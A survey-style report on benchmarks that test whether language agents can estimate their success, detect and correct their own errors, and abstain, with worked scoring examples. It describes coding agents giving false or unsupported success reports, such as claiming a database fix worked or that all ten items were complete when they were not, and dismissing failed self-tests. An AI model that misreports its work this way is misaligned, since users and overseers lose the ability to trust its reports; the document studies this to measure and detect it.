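# Self-evaluation benchmarks for language agents: confidence, error detection and self-correction

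## What it means for a language agent to evaluate itself

A language agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools and reading their results. People now give such agents whole jobs, such as repairing a program or changing a customer's order, and often see only the final report, which they must decide whether to trust. Self-evaluation benchmarks measure how well the agent can help them decide: whether it can estimate its chance of success, notice its own mistakes, correct them, and stop when it should.

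*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed repair from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. A developer's server kept producing errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables, and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread the routine and found the fault only after the developer objected. The routine discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block did, so the new calls created no tables.

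The *model* here is the neural network that produces the text. The *harness*, or scaffold, consists of the prompts, the tools and the control code that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. Each request, such as one to edit a file or run a command, is a *tool call*. The model and harness together make up the agent, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any evaluation of "an agent" evaluates both. The *trajectory* is the full record of the agent's steps on one task. Anthropic distinguishes it from the *outcome*, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. A booking agent's trajectory may end with "Your flight has been booked", while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's system. In the database case, the trajectory contained a real edit and a confident closing statement, and the outcome was a server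 without tables.

### Four abilities that come apart

The agent could have done better in four ways. It could have stated a low probability that the fix would work (stated confidence). It could have noticed that the routine dropped the commands (error detection). It could have repaired the routine before reporting (self-correction). Or it could have stopped and told the developer that it could not confirm the fix (abstention).

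An agent can do any of these without the others. It might give its fix a 40% chance of working because start-up code often goes wrong, without knowing which line is at fault. It might notice that the routine skips commented blocks but leave it unchanged because it thinks this is harmless. It might stop because it cannot restart the server, even though it has found no error. It might also correct the fault by accident while rewriting the routine for another reason.

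The same separations appear in experiments. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, tested eleven models on Foresight-SWE, a set of 212 pairs of changes to open-source software. In each pair, a developer's first change did what it was meant to do but also introduced a defect, which the second change repaired a median of 88 days later. For example, one change made the testing tool Pytest recognise virtual environments by looking for a file that environments made with the package manager conda lacked. The agent gets only the first task, and tests from both changes then show whether it did the job and whether it avoided the defect. On average, agents did the job in 60.7% of cases and did it without the defect in 14.8%. When the researchers described the defect to them, their average success rate was 91.2%, so the agents could repair most of the defects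 but usually failed to notice them unaided. Human developers and reviewers had also let every one of these defects through, so the low figure does not show that agents are worse than people at this.

Agents also commonly notice a problem without stopping. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 64 command-line tasks that could not properly be completed, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks but responded fully correctly in only 26, where it abandoned the task on its own, for the right reason, without inventing a result. The other 28 are not all cases where the agent saw the obstacle and continued, because it could also fall short by stopping for the wrong reason or inventing a result.

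An agent can also withdraw answers without being able to tell which ones are wrong. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models multiple-choice questions and asked them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers across five groups of questions, although it had answered every question in four of those groups correctly. These withdrawals looked like caution but gave almost no information about which answers were wrong.

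### Monitoring and control

An agent that gives a probability or notices a fault is judging its own work, whereas repairing and stopping change what it does next. Psychologists made this distinction well before language models existed. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides thinking into two levels. A student memorises vocabulary at the object level and keeps track of how the memorising is going at the meta-level. *Monitoring* is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. *Control* is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or ends the work.

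Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control provides no information by itself, so a system that regulates itself needs both, and either can fail while the other works. They likened a mechanism with only monitoring to a spy who learns everything about a system but can change nothing in it. In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the more modern example of a self-driving car with a subsystem that reports faults but cannot change how the car drives.

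People are also far from perfect at evaluating themselves. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they then recalled only 49% of the items. The most likely explanation is that they felt sure too soon. Nelson and Narens also warn that people can mistake what is still in short-term memory for what they have learned. They therefore treat a person's report about their own mind the way an optician treats a telescope, as an instrument whose accuracy and distortions need measuring. Benchmark designers do the same with a model that reports 90% confidence. They compare the number with the model's results, regardless of what internal state, if any, it reflects.

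*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) formalizes the scheme for language models, and several tests are now based on it. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chances from 0 to 1 before tackling a problem and again after answering. Higher scores went with more correct answers, so the models had some usable monitoring. But the length of their reasoning was not consistently related to the scores, so a model that rated its chances as poor did not reliably work harder. In an agent, the harness can supply this missing control. Cao and colleagues built one that uses the two scores to determine whether the model should make another attempt.

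Cacioli measures the link between judgement and action directly. His main quantity is the difference between two withdrawal rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong answer}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right answer})$$

A model scores close to 1 if it withdraws its wrong answers and keeps its right ones, and 0 if it keeps everything or withdraws everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average of the 20 models, at 0.39, while five models kept at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. Cacioli says this last pattern is consistent with monitoring without control. It is equally consistent with no monitoring at all, because behaviour alone cannot show whether a model detected its errors and didn't act on them, or never detected them. Telling these apart requires a second measurement, such as the confidence scores that Cao and colleagues collected.

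The distinction also explains why telling an agent to check its work often disappoints. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had fully reviewed the work and that 10 of 10 items were complete. The developer then tried the feature and hit an error, because the database lacked a column the code needed. The developer's instruction supplied the control from outside but left the agent's monitoring as weak as before.

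### Whose work, whose error, and what evidence

Results on self-evaluation are easy to misread without knowing what the agent was checking and what it had to go on.

Checking one's own work differs from checking someone else's. Yang and colleagues built a checker, FaithDetector, that uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare an agent's report with the trajectory behind it. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims that human annotators had marked, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when it was only asked to find unfaithful claims. In both cases, the model was checking reports written by other agents. Those agents had produced the trajectories themselves and still made the claims, but they may have run on weaker models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of being the author.

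The comment bug was a *natural error*, one the agent made in the ordinary course of its work. An *injected error* is one that an experimenter plants, say by misspelling a table name in finished code, and then asks the agent to find. Injected errors are convenient because the experimenter knows where each one is and can make as many as the test needs. But a natural error may be harder for the agent to find than a planted misspelling, because it often comes from a mistaken assumption that the model may make again when it checks the work. Foresight-SWE tests natural errors, since every agent writes its own code. Chen and colleagues plant obstacles in the task, by removing something it needs or making its requirements conflict, and don't alter the agent's own work.

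Self-evaluations also differ in the evidence they use. The restarted server gave the agent *external feedback*, information from outside the model about whether the fix had worked. If the agent had only reread its code and changed its mind, that would have been *intrinsic self-correction*. Among well-known methods, Self-Refine is intrinsic, since a model criticises and revises its own answer. Reflexion uses external feedback, and has the model write down lessons from the task's feedback for later attempts.

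Tests that an agent writes for itself fall between the two. The result comes from outside the model, but the agent chose what to test, and its misunderstanding of the task can carry over into the test. In another of the SWE-chat cases, an agent checked a plugin against a mock-up of the program it was meant for, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung when run with the real program. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build features that change over several stages, work from comparable runs passed the hidden tests only slightly more often when the agent's last test of its own had passed (52.9%) than when it had failed (47.9%). Agents usually dismissed the failures. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined twelve coding tasks that needed only a small fix and that no agent had solved. The agents' fixes compiled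 and passed their own tests, but in ten of the twelve tasks the agent had treated a symptom rather than the cause, or had misjudged how far the fix should reach.

### What a score of tasks solved leaves out

Most agent benchmarks record none of this. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used one, gives an agent a reported problem from a public Python project and passes its solution only if the project's failing tests now pass and no others break. Under that rule the database fix scores zero, and it would have scored zero even if the agent had written that it could not confirm the tables existed, which would have spared the developer a false assurance.

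Suppose two agents each solve 60 tasks out of 100. One reports success every time, while the other reports success on the 60 and flags the remaining 40. Both score 60%, but the first agent's user has to find the 40 failures among 100 reports of success. Real agents also make unfounded claims. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 reports from randomly sampled sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. They also sorted 339 claims that agents had taken back after users challenged them, and 69% of those overstated what the work had achieved. Subtler false claims are probably under-represented in this second sample, because users have to notice a claim is wrong before they can challenge it. An agent can also do the work correctly but misreport it. One agent correctly added four files to a to-do list of six, then reported that the list had grown to fourteen.

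A count of solved tasks can also miss a successful repair. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), researchers replayed a coding agent's runs, correcting a mistaken belief in its reasoning and letting it continue from there. In 34 of these replays, the new code passed more tests. In another 129, the agent fixed the defect but the test results did not change, in part because the tests never exercised the affected behaviour. A study of self-correction that counts only solved tasks will therefore tend to understate how often it succeeds.

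A user who wants errors flagged can pick the wrong model by ranking on accuracy. In Cacioli's battery, with DeepSeek R1 excluded, GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth on the withdrawal measure, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second on withdrawal. These ranks are somewhat uncertain because each model took the test only once and very accurate models make few errors to measure. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, got about three of the 98 questions in one group wrong.

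Rewarding only refusals would be no better, since an agent could do well by refusing every task. Chen and colleagues therefore keep a solvable version of their tasks alongside the impossible ones and score agents on both.

Other benchmarks each test one part of self-evaluation. Tests of stated confidence measure calibration (whether tasks given 70% confidence succeed 70% of the time) and discrimination (whether successes get higher confidence than failures). *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes ObjexMT, which has a model infer the hidden aim of a conversation and state its confidence, and MetaMedQA, which mixes unanswerable questions into a medical exam. AutoMeco compares a model's internal signals with labels marking whether each reasoning step was correct, and Reflection-Bench tests learning from feedback.

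| Ability | Question the benchmark asks | Benchmarks that ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | How likely is this to be right, and do the figures match the results? | ObjexMT; the feasibility estimates of Chen and colleagues |
| Error detection | Is something wrong, and where? | AutoMeco; Foresight-SWE, indirectly, through defects the agent avoids |
| Self-correction | Does the agent do better once it has reason to revise? | Reflection-Bench; Foresight-SWE, when the agent knows the defect |
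| Abstention | Does the agent hold back when it should, and only then? | MetaMedQA; the keep-or-withdraw questions of Cacioli; the impossible tasks of Chen and colleagues |

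## How stated confidence is obtained and scored

To score an agent's confidence, a benchmark needs a probability of success for each task and a record of which tasks the agent completed successfully, which comes from the benchmark's own tests. The probability can come from a number the model writes, from the probabilities it computes for its next word, or from how often its repeated attempts agree. These methods require different amounts of computation and often give different probabilities for the same answer.

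### Asking for a number

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which shows the model the question and its own full response and asks it to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it is that the response is correct. This method works on any model, open or closed, because it needs only text. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, report that it takes 1.7 times as much compute as the bare answer when the answer is a single label. For an agent that has already taken dozens of steps, one more short question adds very little compute.

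Stated confidence values are coarse, though. When Merdjanovska and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-32B classify film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of answers across six models. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings than the usual 0 to 100.

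The format of the request also affects the confidence a model reports. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) asked five models for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea", and as a bet. In the bet, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero. The three formats ranked the questions differently, which suggests that they do not measure the same belief. The rank correlations between them ran from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed on the bet in 27% of those cases, even though answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. All five models were small and came from one family, so larger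 models may be more consistent.

### Reading the probability of "true"

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used these probabilities to have a model judge its own answers. The model first answers a question, then sees the question again with its proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability it gives to "(A)" is *P(True)*. This report classes P(True) as an internal signal because the model never writes a number.

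Anthropic mainly tested models trained only to predict text, with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Judging their own free-form answers was harder, and with no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing a model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and long mathematical solutions than for short answers. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and the gap grew with model size.

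Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate *P(IK)*, the probability that "I know" the answer, before answering. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra model output to predict the share that would be correct. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

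P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, the team trained two models on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model B got right. Model B averaged 48% on its own questions and 41% on model A's. So the estimates did reflect what each model in particular knew, but only slightly.

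Later work changed both the method and the models. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) ask the model whether its answer is correct, then divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Without this division, a model that tends to begin its reply with another word gets a low score for a reason unrelated to its answer. Dividing this way greatly raised average discrimination for Gemma-3-4B but made no difference for GLM-4-9B. The method also works without worked examples in the prompt.

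Most current models have also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred or correct outputs. Xie and colleagues found that P(True)-style scores in such models cluster near 0 and 1. They used one model's scores to decide when it should look up more information. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to only 31%, so the threshold gave the user little control. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a 2023 finding that the confidence a model states after training on human feedback can be better calibrated than its token probabilities, though it is still too high.

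Limited access to model internals is another obstacle. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 common confidence methods, and 16 of them work only on open models because they need token probabilities or other internals. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that return no token probabilities. Posts on developer forums suggest that access varies by model and setting. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reports getting token probabilities from GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, but not from its mini version. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another developer reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

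### Comparing repeated attempts

If a model gives the same answer in nine of ten samples, its confidence by this method is 90%. Sampling works on closed models, but ten samples cost about ten times as much as one, and an agent has to run the whole task ten times. Someone must also decide when two attempts agree, which is easy for numbers but hard for code changes that behave the same despite differing in every line.

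Findings differ on whether it is worth drawing several answers to measure how often they agree. Ghosh and colleagues drew ten answers to each factual or mathematical question and found that agreement was the most informative signal they measured. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that agreement among four samples separated right from wrong labels less well than asking the model to state its confidence as a number. The number of samples probably explains part of the difference, since four samples allow only a few levels of agreement. Agreement also cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

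### Four scores

Suppose an agent attempts $n$ tasks. Let $p_i$ be its confidence on task $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A bar marks an average, so $\bar y$ is the base rate, the share of tasks that succeed.

*Overconfidence* is average confidence minus the base rate:

$$\text{Overconfidence} = \bar p - \bar y$$

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted 77% success and achieved 22%, an overconfidence of 0.55.

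Overconfidence can be zero when large errors in opposite directions cancel. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces this problem by sorting the predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averaging the gaps without their signs. With $n_b$ tasks in bin $b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

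$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It compares every success with every failure and gives one point if the success had the higher confidence and half a point for a tie. With $n_1$ successes and $n_0$ failures:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbf 1[p_i>p_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[p_i=p_j]\right)$$

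Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The Brier score has a property that the other three lack. An agent gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, which makes the Brier score a *proper* scoring rule. If a task will succeed with probability $q$ and the agent states $p$, its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on $p$, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, only when $p=q$.

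Squaring the distance between confidence and outcome matters because, without it, an agent with a 30% chance of success that states confidence $p$ has an expected loss of $0.3 + 0.4p$, which is lowest when it states 0%. How the score is calculated matters even more when the score is also used as a reward in training.

### Three agents and a reviewer

Suppose three agents attempt the same ten tasks, and each succeeds on the same three. Agent A always states 70% confidence, Agent B always states 30%, and Agent C states 90% on the three successes and 60% on the seven failures.

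| Agent | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.255 | 1 |

For C, the successes contribute $0.3 \times |0.9-1| = 0.03$ to the ECE and the failures contribute $0.7 \times |0.6-0| = 0.42$. Its Brier score is $(3 \times 0.1^2 + 7 \times 0.6^2)/10 = 0.255$.

B has the best ECE and Brier score, but C is the most useful for deciding which tasks to review. A reviewer who checks the seven tasks with C's lowest confidence scores finds all seven failures. A and B each give every task the same confidence score, so a reviewer using either one checks seven tasks chosen at random and finds 4.9 failures on average.

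The reviewer has to know how to interpret C's confidence scores. C gives each of its seven failures 60%, so a reviewer who checked only tasks scored below 50% would miss all of them. The reviewer could use some earlier tasks with known outcomes to learn that the threshold should fall between 60% and 90%. B's number is more useful for a different decision, such as whether to give the agent this kind of work.

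The Brier score favours B because it combines calibration with discrimination. When all predictions in a bin are identical, it splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base-rate term}}$$

*Resolution* measures how far the bins' success rates differ from the overall rate. B scores $0 - 0 + 0.21$, so it has no calibration error, but its stated confidence does not distinguish successes from failures. C scores $0.255 - 0.21 + 0.21$, so it has the highest resolution possible on these tasks, but its calibration error is larger than its resolution.

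Real confidence signals show the same contrast. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions, of which models answered 28% correctly. After adjustment to past results, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among ten samples. But stated confidence stayed near the base rate, much like agent B's. Agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The five open models that Xie and colleagues tested were closer to agent C, with average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81 and ECEs of 0.11 to 0.26. *Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?* reports that, among eleven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, those better at judging their own solutions tended to be worse calibrated.

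A reviewer also needs enough different confidence values to choose a useful cut-off. In the film-review test of Merdjanovska and colleagues, setting aside the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% meant setting aside 39.7%, because the model had used no value in between. The researchers replaced each digit the model wrote with the probability-weighted average of all the digits it might have written. This turned eight values into 630 and reduced the share set aside to reach 98% to 28.1%. The method needs token probabilities, which many closed models do not provide.

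Brier scores are hard to compare across tasks with different base rates. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time and always states 5% confidence scores 0.0475, close to the perfect score of 0, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. Kadavath and colleagues met this problem on coding questions, where small models got good Brier scores because nearly all their answers were wrong and easy to reject.

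AUROC also depends on the tasks, because successes are easy to separate from failures when some tasks are trivial and the others are impossible. Liu and colleagues describe a measure from psychology, the *M-ratio*, that is meant to correct for this. It compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it should, given the model's skill at the task. In one case they report, AUROC and the M-ratio ranked models in exactly opposite orders. The M-ratio usually requires a fixed set of answers, so it is hard to apply to an agent that writes software.

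### Recalibration after the fact

If A's 70% has meant 30% in the past, a user can simply read it as 30%. *Platt scaling* does this for a whole range of confidence values. It converts each stated probability to log-odds, $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fits a curve to past tasks whose outcomes are known:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The slope $a$ stretches or compresses the log-odds, and $b$ shifts them up or down. Fitting finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the past outcomes most probable. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the user first has to cap it at, say, 99%.

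Kadavath and colleagues used a simpler version on a model trained with human feedback. They divided its log-probabilities by 2.5, which largely fixed its calibration on three tests. For a choice between two options, this is the same as setting $a=0.4$ and $b=0$, and it turns 99% into 86%. This scaling would not fix agent A, which needs the shift $b$, because 70% stays above 50% however much it shrinks.

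Platt scaling turns A into B, which no rescaling can improve. It would move C's 90% towards 100% and its 60% towards 0%, and C's Brier score would fall towards zero. C's poor calibration is therefore much easier to fix than B's lack of discrimination, although ten tasks are far too few to fit the scaling reliably.

A rising curve cannot improve discrimination. If $a$ is positive, scaling preserves the order of tasks by confidence, including any ties, so every comparison in the AUROC formula gives the same result as before. Fitting a separate curve to each type of task can raise the AUROC of the combined set, because the curves add information about which types are hard. The reviewer can use that information, but it comes from past results and not from the agent's judgement of its own work.

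Recalibration also fails when the base rate shifts. Suppose an agent reports "high" confidence on 80% of its successes and 40% of its failures. If it succeeds on 50 of 100 tasks, it reports "high" on 40 successes and 20 failures, so Platt scaling maps "high" to 67%. If it succeeds on only 10 of 100 harder tasks, it reports "high" on 8 successes and 36 failures. Its success rate when it reports "high" is now 18%, but the fitted curve still gives 67%. The AUROC is 0.70 in both cases.

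If the 80% and 40% still hold, the user can check enough new tasks to estimate the new base rate, then correct the curve by adding the change in the base rate's log-odds to $b$. This correction fails if the agent judges the new tasks less well, as happened with P(IK). Trained only on trivia, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on a passage-completion test, where it gave low scores to almost everything.

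### How much 100 tasks can show

Agent benchmarks are often small because each task is expensive to run, and an AUROC from 100 tasks is imprecise. A standard approximation for its standard error, from Hanley and McNeil (1982), is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_0-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

where $A$ is the measured AUROC. With 30 successes, 70 failures and an AUROC of 0.70, the standard error is 0.06 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.82. With only 10 successes it runs from 0.51 to 0.89, which barely excludes guessing. Two agents tested on separate sets of 100 tasks, with 30 successes each, would need AUROCs about 0.17 apart before the difference was clear. Halving the interval takes about four times as many tasks.

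ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 60% confidence, and on 60% of an equal number of tasks where it states 80% confidence. If all the tasks share one bin, average confidence and success rate are both 70%, so the ECE is 0. If each confidence level has its own bin, the ECE is 0.20. Wide bins can therefore hide miscalibration, even when the agent is more confident on the tasks it fails more often.

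Narrow bins hold few tasks, so chance alone can produce calibration error. With ten tasks in a bin, a perfectly calibrated agent that states 70% confidence will have a success rate that differs from 70% by about 11 percentage points on average. The number of bins also affects comparisons between methods. Ghosh and colleagues found that a classifier that uses the model's internal state had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. On the same questions, the ECE of stated confidence went from 0.037 to 0.033, so the gap between the two methods shrank from 0.013 to 0.001.

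Kadavath et al. and Xie et al. instead put the same number of predictions in each of ten bins, which avoids nearly empty bins. But when a model gives exactly 95% confidence for more than half of its answers, this method has to split predictions with the same confidence among several bins. The ECE then depends partly on the order in which the software sorts them.

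## Can agents predict whether they will succeed?

Language agents nearly always overestimate how often they will succeed. The size of the overestimate depends on the model, the tasks and when they are asked. Their confidence usually helps predict which tasks they will fail, but on long coding tasks it is often such a weak predictor that a test of 100 tasks cannot distinguish it from guessing.

### Before a single task

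Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, started with the simplest case, problems that a model can answer in one reply. They used the 1,140 Python problems in BigCodeBench. They showed the model each problem, told it not to solve it, and asked for the probability that it would succeed in a single attempt. They warned the model in the prompt that failing after predicting success would have serious consequences, but did not mention overconfidence. They then had the model attempt the problem separately and tested its code.

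Some of the models can reason at length before they reply. The researchers switched this off because a model could otherwise solve the whole task in its hidden reasoning before predicting that it would succeed. The results therefore describe these models in a weaker setting than the one most people use.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most distinguished their successes from their failures better than chance (AUROC above 0.5). The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and tended to discriminate better, though most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either measure, so better programming ability does not necessarily come with better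 predictions of success.

### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor who received nine offers in a row, each to solve one BigCodeBench problem. For each offer, it stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. It earned a dollar for correct code and lost a dollar for incorrect code. Earlier offers, submissions and results stayed in the conversation, and the model was instructed to treat past failures as a sign that it had been overconfident.

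Barkan and colleagues wanted every model to face the same odds. They took 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and used them to build every possible sequence of nine solvable or unsolvable problems. This gave $2^9 = 512$ trials with an overall success rate of 50%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the researchers replaced the problems on which either model's result differed from that of the earlier models. The design leaves out the 676 problems that some models solved and others failed, so the contracts are probably easier to sort into solvable and unsolvable than ordinary work.

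Suppose a model accepts a share $a$ of the contracts it can fulfil and a share $b$ of those it cannot. Its expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

$$\tfrac12 a - \tfrac12 b.$$

Perfect foresight earns 50 cents per contract. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does accepting half of the contracts at random.

Over the nine offers, GPT-4.1 kept accepting, its average estimate barely moved, and its profit stayed near zero. The October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first. More capable models generally learned more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained overconfident, with average estimates above 50% even after a run of contracts in which they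 could not solve half the problems.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more even though its AUROC, which measures how well it tells solvable problems from unsolvable ones, did not improve. Profit also depends on how high an estimate must be before the model accepts a contract, and past results can show where to set that threshold, as with agent C in the earlier example. Sonnet 3.5 already had some usable information about its limits, and a few losses were enough to make it act on it.

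### Where the losses come from

A model could lose money because its probability estimates are wrong or because its decisions don't follow them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had at the time. For each amount, they fitted a cut-off, the estimated probability above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. In every model, these cut-offs accounted for nearly all the decisions.

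They then worked out how much each model must value money to use those cut-offs. Let $u(w)$ be the value, or utility, that it places on having $w$ dollars. At the cut-off $p_T$ it should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Only relative values matter, so one can set $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$. A model with no money and a cut-off of 75% then has $u(-1) = -3$, so losing a dollar counts three times as much as winning one. A model that maximized average profit would use a cut-off of 50%, and all the models had higher cut-offs.

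Barkan and colleagues also count it as evidence of rationality that each model's utility always rises with wealth. But this follows from the equation. It can be rearranged as

$$p_T\,[u(w+1)-u(w)] = (1-p_T)\,[u(w)-u(w-1)],$$

so if one extra dollar has positive value then every other dollar must too, whatever the cut-off, as long as it lies strictly between 0 and 100%. All the real evidence is in the finding that the models kept to a cut-off.

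That finding is enough to attribute the losses to inaccurate probabilities. A model that estimates an 80% chance of success on contracts it fulfils half the time, and accepts any contract above 60%, acts reasonably given its estimates. It breaks even because those estimates are too high. With accurate probabilities, the same rule would have led it to decline the losing contracts.

I would put less weight on the result as evidence that stated confidence guides decisions in general.

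The model wrote its probability just before its decision, on the same line, which may partly explain why the decision followed the number. Ghosh and colleagues found much less agreement between stated numbers and bets in small models. A cautious cut-off, above 50%, could mean either that a model gives extra weight to losses or that it has learned to discount its own estimates.

### After every tool call

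The third experiment in Barkan and colleagues used real agent tasks, 499 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Each of ten models had up to 70 tool calls to fix a reported bug. The model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and again after submitting its fix. The prompt said that accurate estimates mattered more than success on the task. The models could reason this time, because none could complete such a task by reasoning alone before giving its first estimate.

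For most models, predictions did not improve as the agent learned more about the task, contrary to the researchers' expectation. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the first in four of the ten cases: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off.

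The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence initially rose faster on the tasks they went on to solve, but it kept rising on the tasks they went on to fail, and the gap shrank. Several of these models recovered some of the ability to distinguish the two when asked to reflect on the finished repair. Reasoning models were no better at any of this than non-reasoning models, and in some cases worse.

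It is unknown whether people would do better, since a comparison with programmers on tasks this long would have been very expensive. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and described it as increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), meaning that models had seen some of its material in training. A model may solve such a task by remembering the solution, which has little to do with how hard the task looks.

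### Asking a second copy of the model

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines in about four files on average. For each model, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. This agent could read files and search the project's history but could not run code or change anything.

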